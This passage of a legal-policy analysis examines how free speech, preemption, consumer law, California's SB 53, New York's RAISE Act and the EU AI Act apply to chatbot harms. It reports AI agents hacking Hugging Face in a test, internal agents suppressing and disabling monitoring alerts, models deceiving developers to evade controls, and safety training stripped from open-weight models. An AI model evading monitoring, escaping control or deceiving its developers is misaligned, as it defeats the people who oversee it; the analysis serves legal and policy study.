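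Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of customers too young to buy. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had likened its characters to those in video games without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" communicate ideas as a game does. She quoted Barrett's doubts and thought Character.AI looked more like a tool that makes choices in a person's place than one that carries out a person's choices.

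She did not hold that the output is not speech. Reports of the case often blur this, and so do some criticisms of it.

Her rulings on state law matter just as much to later cases:

- **Product liability.** Courts don't treat ideas or words as products, but Conway allowed the claims as far as they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design.
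- **Florida's consumer statute.** Garcia could sue over characters that insisted they were real people, since she alleged that her son had believed them. Conway also counted the characters that posed as licensed therapists as deceptive, but noted that Garcia never said he had believed in their licences.
- **A criminal statute as a standard of care.** Florida makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online for a child under 16. Garcia argued that the company was negligent because it had broken that law, and Conway let the claim continue, mainly because neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation can be a simulation.

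Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct was not aimed at the mother.

Conway's treatment of the consumer statute is useful to attorneys general because she described the characters' false statements as the company's deception. She reasoned that the company developed, distributed and promoted characters that would make those statements. The Florida Attorney General's argument that ChatGPT "feigns human compassion" has the same structure.

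AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the speech ruling a mistake. The free speech group FIRE (2025) backed an early appeal, arguing that people now depend on AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. Conway refused permission for that appeal in July 2025, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026). The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, so no higher court will review her decision, which does not bind other judges.

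The critics are probably right that an appeals court would treat a chatbot's sentences as speech, if only because they convey ideas to readers even though a machine composed them. But such a ruling would not have ended Garcia's case, because a missing age check does not convey an idea.

In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams was similarly cautious when she let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over chatbot answers that falsely linked him to sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel issues for later. One of these is Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately biased its model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams refused to dismiss it before discovery. A chatbot's account of its own training is very weak evidence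 of its makers' intent, since models readily produce false explanations of this kind.

### Incitement and instructions

If a chatbot's output is speech, a plaintiff can still win by showing that it belongs to a category the First Amendment does not protect. Incitement is the best-known category but the least useful here. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker directs it at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot that tells a user that political violence is sometimes justified would not meet that test, since no person directed the remark at producing lawless action and the user may do nothing for months.

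Instructions are different from advocacy. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech that is an integral part of a crime. For example, it doesn't protect a robber's demand that a bank clerk hand over the money, or an accomplice's explanation of how to open the safe.

*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) applied this reasoning to *Hit Man*, a murder manual that James Perry had followed. Lawrence Horn had hired Perry to kill his former wife and their disabled son, and Perry also killed the boy's nurse. The victims' families sued Paladin, the book's publisher, for aiding and abetting the murders.

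Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected it regardless of its intent. For that purpose, it conceded that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, that it knew they would use the book to plan contract killings, and that it had in fact assisted Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg*. The Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that detailed, step-by-step instructions for murder are not abstract advocacy and that using words is no defence to intentionally assisting a crime. It added that a jury could have found intent from the book's contents and marketing, even without Paladin's concessions. In 1999, shortly before trial, Paladin settled, paid the families and stopped selling the book.

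Part of that reasoning applies to chatbots. A model can give instructions at least as detailed as those in *Hit Man* and adapt them to the user's own target and materials. Intent would be harder to prove, because no AI company will concede that it wants to help murderers, and the marketing of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't suggest it. The Fourth Circuit also warned that the First Amendment may well require more than proof that a publisher could have foreseen, or even knew, that some readers would misuse the information. Without such a requirement, the publisher of a chemistry textbook could be liable if a reader used it to build a bomb.

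Section 842(p) largely avoids this problem because it requires either intent or knowledge of a particular person's plan. That is why the Fourth Circuit could uphold the knowledge branch in Christopher Arthur's case in 2025. If a reviewer at an AI company knew that a user was planning a bombing and let the chatbot keep explaining detonators, free speech would be a poor defence. If nobody knew, the company would not have broken the statute.

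The defence is therefore most useful against civil claims that don't require knowledge. A plaintiff who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove what anyone at OpenAI knew about the Florida State University gunman, but is then asking a court to impose liability for accurate information that the company didn't know would help a killer. Joshi says that free speech can't shield OpenAI's conduct, and her best argument is probably Conway's, that the claim is about missing safeguards. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that there was little to safeguard against, because ChatGPT gave neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent. If the transcripts support this, both the negligence claim and Conway's argument become much weaker.

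### Wrong answers and false advertising

Free speech also gives some protection to mistakes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. A chatbot falls somewhere between the two. Someone who asks it about the history of penicillin is using it like an encyclopedia, while someone who enters her prescriptions and asks whether they are safe to take together is using it more like a chart.

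A state can't solve this problem just by banning false answers. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to hold that speech loses First Amendment protection merely because it is false.

The First Amendment protects advertising far less than most other speech. Under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), commercial speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading to receive any First Amendment protection. DoNotPay therefore had no free speech defense for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" if the claim was misleading, and OpenAI has none for false statements to its customers.

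Companies will dispute what counts as advertising, since many of the statements in the OpenAI cases come from blog posts, interviews and safety policies. California's courts take an unusually broad view. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a man sued under the UCL over letters and press releases in which Nike defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech because Nike was making factual statements about its own operations to an audience that included customers. OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and monitoring fit that description closely, though Sam Altman's opinions about the future of humanity fit it much less well.

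The First Amendment also limits what a court can order a company to do. An order to stop making a false claim is unlikely to be a problem. Courts seldom allow orders that restrict speech by its content, such as one barring ChatGPT from discussing a subject. An order to check users' ages is more likely to survive, since the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites in 2025.

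A pending case may affect whether companies can be ordered to disclose facts such as a model's error rate. xAI is challenging a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law compels speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the trial court refused to suspend the law and that xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for the more lenient review that courts generally give to rules requiring accurate facts about a product. If xAI won broadly, companies could use the ruling to resist disclosure orders under ordinary consumer statutes.

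### The executive order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. On its instructions, the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge such laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of them, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require a model to alter its "truthful outputs".

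That last instruction rests on the theory that a model deceives its user, in violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, when it alters a true answer to satisfy a state rule. The order's example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. This argument for preemption has several weaknesses. The FTC Act has no clause overriding state consumer law, and a federal appeals court held in 1985 that Congress did not intend the Act to occupy the field. A policy statement is an agency's opinion and can't displace a statute. A company could also obey both laws by telling users what it had changed.

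This theory barely applies to ordinary consumer statutes. Florida and California want companies to stop making false statements, which does not require altering true ones. A company might argue that a court order restricting accurate information about guns would force it to alter truthful output, but a chatbot that declines to answer has not told the user anything false.

A president also cannot preempt state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution, and its constitutional argument will probably be that state rules burden interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A general ban on deceiving customers would be even harder to challenge.

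Existing federal statutes can block claims in particular areas. The *Bouck* investors got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false ads, but they lost in June 2026 because a 1998 securities law bars many state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy shares. Florida's children's privacy claim faces a similar but smaller risk. The federal privacy law it relies on overrides inconsistent state rules, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that state claims matching the federal requirements can go ahead.

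### What Congress might do

Congress could preempt far more. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the idea has returned several times. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws "while respecting federalism and State rights" (quoted in Rinkerman). Its framework would let states enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, but would stop them from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of a model. Those two principles conflict in a case like Florida's, which relies on a general consumer statute but is based partly on a gunman's use of ChatGPT.

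In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill, the Great American AI Act, would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

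GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the House draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". That wording could reach general consumer statutes even though none of them mentions AI. In 1978 Congress preempted state laws "related to" airlines' prices, routes and services, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court held that this stopped state attorneys general from using their general consumer statutes against misleading fare advertisements. Unless Congress expressly protected general laws, OpenAI could cite *Morales* against a suit over how it tests its models. A claim about ChatGPT's advertising to parents would be less likely to be preempted, because advertising is further from "development".

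The table sets out how the defences stand against weapons claims, such as those under section 842(p), and against claims about deception or design.

| Defence | Weapons claims | Deception claims | Design claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | No defence to a federal charge; weak against state and civil claims when the model wrote the answer | No help with a company's own promises | Weak, except for features that only spread users' content |
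| Free speech | Strong for information given without knowledge of a plan; poor if someone knew | Poor for false advertising; better for wrong answers | Undecided; strongest against orders that dictate what a chatbot may say |
| Preemption | None against a federal charge; little against state claims today | Little today; depends on the wording of any new federal law | Little today; most exposed if Congress preempts laws on AI development |

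## What do existing statutes leave uncovered, and what do AI-specific laws add?

Even if Section 230, free speech and preemption all fail as defences, an AI company can do a lot of damage without breaking a pre-AI statute. No such statute requires the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to test it before release, tell anyone when a model escapes, or say anything about safety. Consumer protection law works well against companies that lie to their customers, but much less well when a company builds something dangerous and keeps quiet. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that fill some of these gaps, mainly for the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under it yet.

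### Five situations under the old laws

The table applies the laws from earlier sections to five situations. In the first two, the chatbot correctly explains how to wire a detonator.

| Situation | Laws most likely to apply | Who could act, and when | What they could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a user with no stated plan | Unfairness statutes; negligence or product liability | Attorneys general, if such answers are likely to cause injury; victims, after an injury | Penalties and court orders; compensation |
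| Same answer to a user who has announced an attack | Section 842(p), if an employee knew; negligence and negligent entrustment | Federal prosecutors, once the chatbot answers; victims, after the attack | A fine of up to $500,000 for the company, or prison for staff; compensation |
| False claim that a model is safe | Section 5 of the FTC Act; state consumer statutes | The FTC and attorneys general, once the company publishes the claim; buyers who lost money | Court orders and refunds; state penalties |
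| Dangerous model used only inside the company | Public nuisance; unfairness; hacking statutes, if someone intended a break-in | Attorneys general, usually after an escape; a business that the model attacked | Court orders and penalties; compensation |
| Open-weight model that others have altered | For the developer, deception over its own claims, and perhaps negligence; for the user, whatever crime he commits | Attorneys general and buyers, once the developer makes a false claim; prosecutors and victims, after misuse | Penalties and refunds; prison for the user; compensation |

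In the first situation, the answer is accurate and the company has not lied to anyone. If the user does nothing with it, the only plausible plaintiff is an attorney general who can show that the company routinely gives out such answers and that they are likely to hurt people. In the second situation, if no employee has read the user's announcement, a prosecutor has no stronger a case than in the first, and the victims can only sue for negligence after the explosion.

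Existing laws barely apply to an internal model until it escapes. The company has not sold the model and may not have made any promises about it, and a court will want proof that injury is probable before ruling that a research project is a nuisance.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the billions of numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. Retraining can remove the model's safeguards. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of a Meta model for less than $200. If somebody does this and uses the result to plan a bombing, the original developer can't read the conversations or cut off access. It can't know of the plan, so the knowledge branch of section 842(p) doesn't apply.

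The victims could sue the developer for negligence or a defective product, and the developer would blame the alteration to the model. In many states that defence fails if the maker could have foreseen the alteration, and developers have known for years that people remove safeguards. But the victims would also have to show that this model made a difference, which is hard if the bomber could have downloaded a rival developer's model instead.

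### Recurring gaps

Drug makers need the Food and Drug Administration's approval before they sell a new medicine, and carmakers must certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. AI developers face neither requirement. Skipping a test can count against a developer in a negligence suit, but only after an injury. Skipping a test can also support a deception case, but generally only if the developer claimed to have run it.

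A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by saying less, and some labs seem to be promising less. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Competition is probably a bigger reason than fear of lawsuits, but consumer law does little to discourage companies from weakening or abandoning their promises.

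Other gaps depend on who brings the case. Prosecutors must prove a state of mind that a company's staff rarely have, and private plaintiffs under the UCL must have lost money or property. Attorneys general face neither requirement, but the penalties they can seek depend little on the scale of the harm. The maximum UCL penalty for a misleading web page that a court counts as one violation is $2,500, even if the page leads to a hundred deaths.

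Both state officials and private plaintiffs can struggle to get evidence. Bonta had subpoena power, and he says OpenAI still gave him very little. A bereaved family has no subpoena power before it sues, and often can't get documents until a judge refuses to dismiss the case.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that much work. Most of the duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the act, as the California Legislature passed it, these large developers must:

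- publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which covers models they use only internally, and comply with it
- publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
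- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and narrowed the incidents that developers must report.

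The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says he wanted to turn the voluntary commitments of companies such as Google and OpenAI into legal duties so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. Under the act, a large developer can be liable even if it made no promises and no one bought its product, was misled or was injured.

SB 53 lists the subjects a company's framework must cover, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and uses outside assessors, but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a framework can still promise little. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't create a duty to take care. In its findings, the legislature says only that safety will depend partly on developers taking care.

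SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only the largest disasters. The shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge fall well short of its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The act also does little about altered open-weight models. The original developer must still publish its framework and assessments, but a hobbyist who removes the safeguards has no duties because he hasn't used 10^26 operations himself.

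### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state told the public that the July 2026 attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, meaning death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report such deception if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

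KQED read that exception as covering OpenAI's test. This is debatable, because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But the state would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A later discovery may come closer to the fourth category. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is due in January 2027.

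In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the act to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener that would have required reports of some incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt.

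### The Midas Project's complaints

On February 10, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards in its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had released the coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, days earlier. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

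OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this in testing. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

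This dispute would hardly be worth a lawsuit under the older statutes. A regulator alleging deception would have to show that a passage about safeguards against misaligned models was likely to influence customers, and few programmers choose a coding tool based on such safeguards. Under SB 53, the attorney general would only have to prove that OpenAI hadn't followed its own framework.

The judge would still have to decide what the framework means. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should read safety frameworks the same way. If they don't, companies will have a reason to write vague frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged breach embarrassing because the act requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

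In September, the group made a second accusation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than the first dispute, since a judge can check whether OpenAI published the assessments.

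The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, it has announced no suit for SB 53 penalties. When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, his complaint's title page cited the UCL and nuisance law, not SB 53. He accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, which could bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. But the older laws have advantages for him. The UCL has no good-faith exception and lets him claim profits, and he doesn't have to connect the alleged conduct to a risk of 50 deaths.

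Private plaintiffs may try to enforce SB 53 through the UCL. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so a plaintiff with standing could argue that ignoring a published framework is an "unlawful" practice under the UCL. Companies will reply that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce the act. AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, depends on the UCL even more. It has no enforcement clause, so Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through the UCL. xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation. SB 53 is less exposed to that argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

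### New York, companion chatbots and the European Union

**New York.** The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. None of the older statutes contains such a rule. The bill would also have required reports of incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for one of its authors told the San Francisco Public Press that these could include events that had not yet hurt anyone.

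Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the release ban and brought much of the text closer to SB 53. New York's law may therefore not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face either. It takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

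California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also follow a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break.

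Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, even if they haven't bought anything. If the act had existed when Adam Raine died, his parents would have had a more direct claim under it than under a law against unlicensed psychology. OpenAI might still have argued that ChatGPT isn't a companion chatbot, since the act excludes some bots used only for work, research or customer service.

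In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a child who suffers "an actual harm", or the child's parent, can sue under the law. It was the only one of the AI and privacy bills the firm reviewed that gives private people the right to sue.

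The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. They must do this testing even if they never promised to. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to order its withdrawal.

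The act still leaves two of the five situations largely uncovered. Its duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, so a model used only inside a company mostly falls outside them. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who alters a model as its new provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and a $200 job uses less than that.

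| Gap in the old laws | SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 243 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to test | Developers must follow their own published plan | Operators need a suicide-prevention protocol | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk |
| Needs a false statement or a sale | No | No | No |
| Mental state | SB 53 excuses reasonable, good-faith statements | Some duties apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor | Fines require intent or negligence |
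| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone whom a violation injures | No private claim for compensation; the Commission enforces |
| Acts only after harm | Plans come first, but incident reports mostly follow harm | Duties come first, but private suits follow injury | Duties apply from release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None, but damages of at least $1,000 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
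| Access to evidence | Confidential reports to the state | Annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Documents and access to the model |

Victims in Europe will have to rely on other laws for compensation. A new EU directive treats software as a product and lets judges order companies to disclose evidence, but it covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

### Is existing law enough?

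Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress in May 2025 to pause new state AI laws. He argues that consumer protection, civil rights, product liability and other general laws already cover much of the harm people fear from AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI companies, argued the same year that governments should punish harmful uses of AI, largely under existing law, rather than regulate model development.

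Old statutes have advantages. Judges have interpreted words like "deceptive" for decades, so lawyers can predict much of how they will rule. A false medical claim is unlawful whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and a company can't escape liability by arguing that its product isn't "AI". The Hugging Face attack is good evidence of this. California had a law written for frontier models, but within seven months the first big incident fell outside its definitions, and Bonta turned to nuisance, a far older law.

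Critics also worry that new laws favour the companies that help write them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", a month after the company endorsed SB 53. A licensing system could well have that effect, but SB 53 requires no licence and exempts companies below its computing threshold, so most start-ups have no obligations under it.

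Some of the officials who rely most on old statutes think those statutes are not enough. The 25 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026 asked for a federal framework, and Florida's James Uthmeier wants a new criminal law for chatbot makers. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin compared OpenAI to a lettuce supplier that had withdrawn its lettuce during a federal investigation into an outbreak. He said OpenAI was admitting that such an attack might happen again. No agency had authority over OpenAI's tests comparable to the authority federal investigators have in a food outbreak.

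*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on the ground that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk gives the state evidence for better laws later. The report calls the act a "critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, but the argument is a direct answer to Thierer's, because lawsuits under general statutes produce evidence slowly and usually after someone is hurt.

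This approach depends on the state finding out when a company breaks its commitments. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Both public accusations against OpenAI under the act so far came from a small watchdog group. California has since passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale describes as creating a state-recognised system for independent verification of AI.

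Stretching an old statute can also be unfair to the defendant. Due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids, and an engineer can't easily tell from the word "unfair" how flattering a chatbot may be. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the broadcasts. OpenAI's request in October 2026 for rules that apply to every AI company reflects a similar concern, though OpenAI has not put its objection in those terms.

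The fair-notice defence is weaker for a company that has already had a warning. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers broke into a hotel group's computers three times. The company argued that the FTC had never told it what level of security the ban on unfair practices required. An appeals court ruled that the company needed notice only that the statute could cover its conduct, and that it had that notice after the second attack. By that reasoning, OpenAI's fair-notice argument is much stronger for its first escaped agent than for its eightieth.

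Vagueness may matter more when a judge writes the order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order was too vague about what the laboratory had to do. An order telling OpenAI to adopt "adequate safeguards" would be open to the same objection. An order to follow a specific commitment in OpenAI's framework, such as testing each new model for loss of control before release, would be much easier to enforce.
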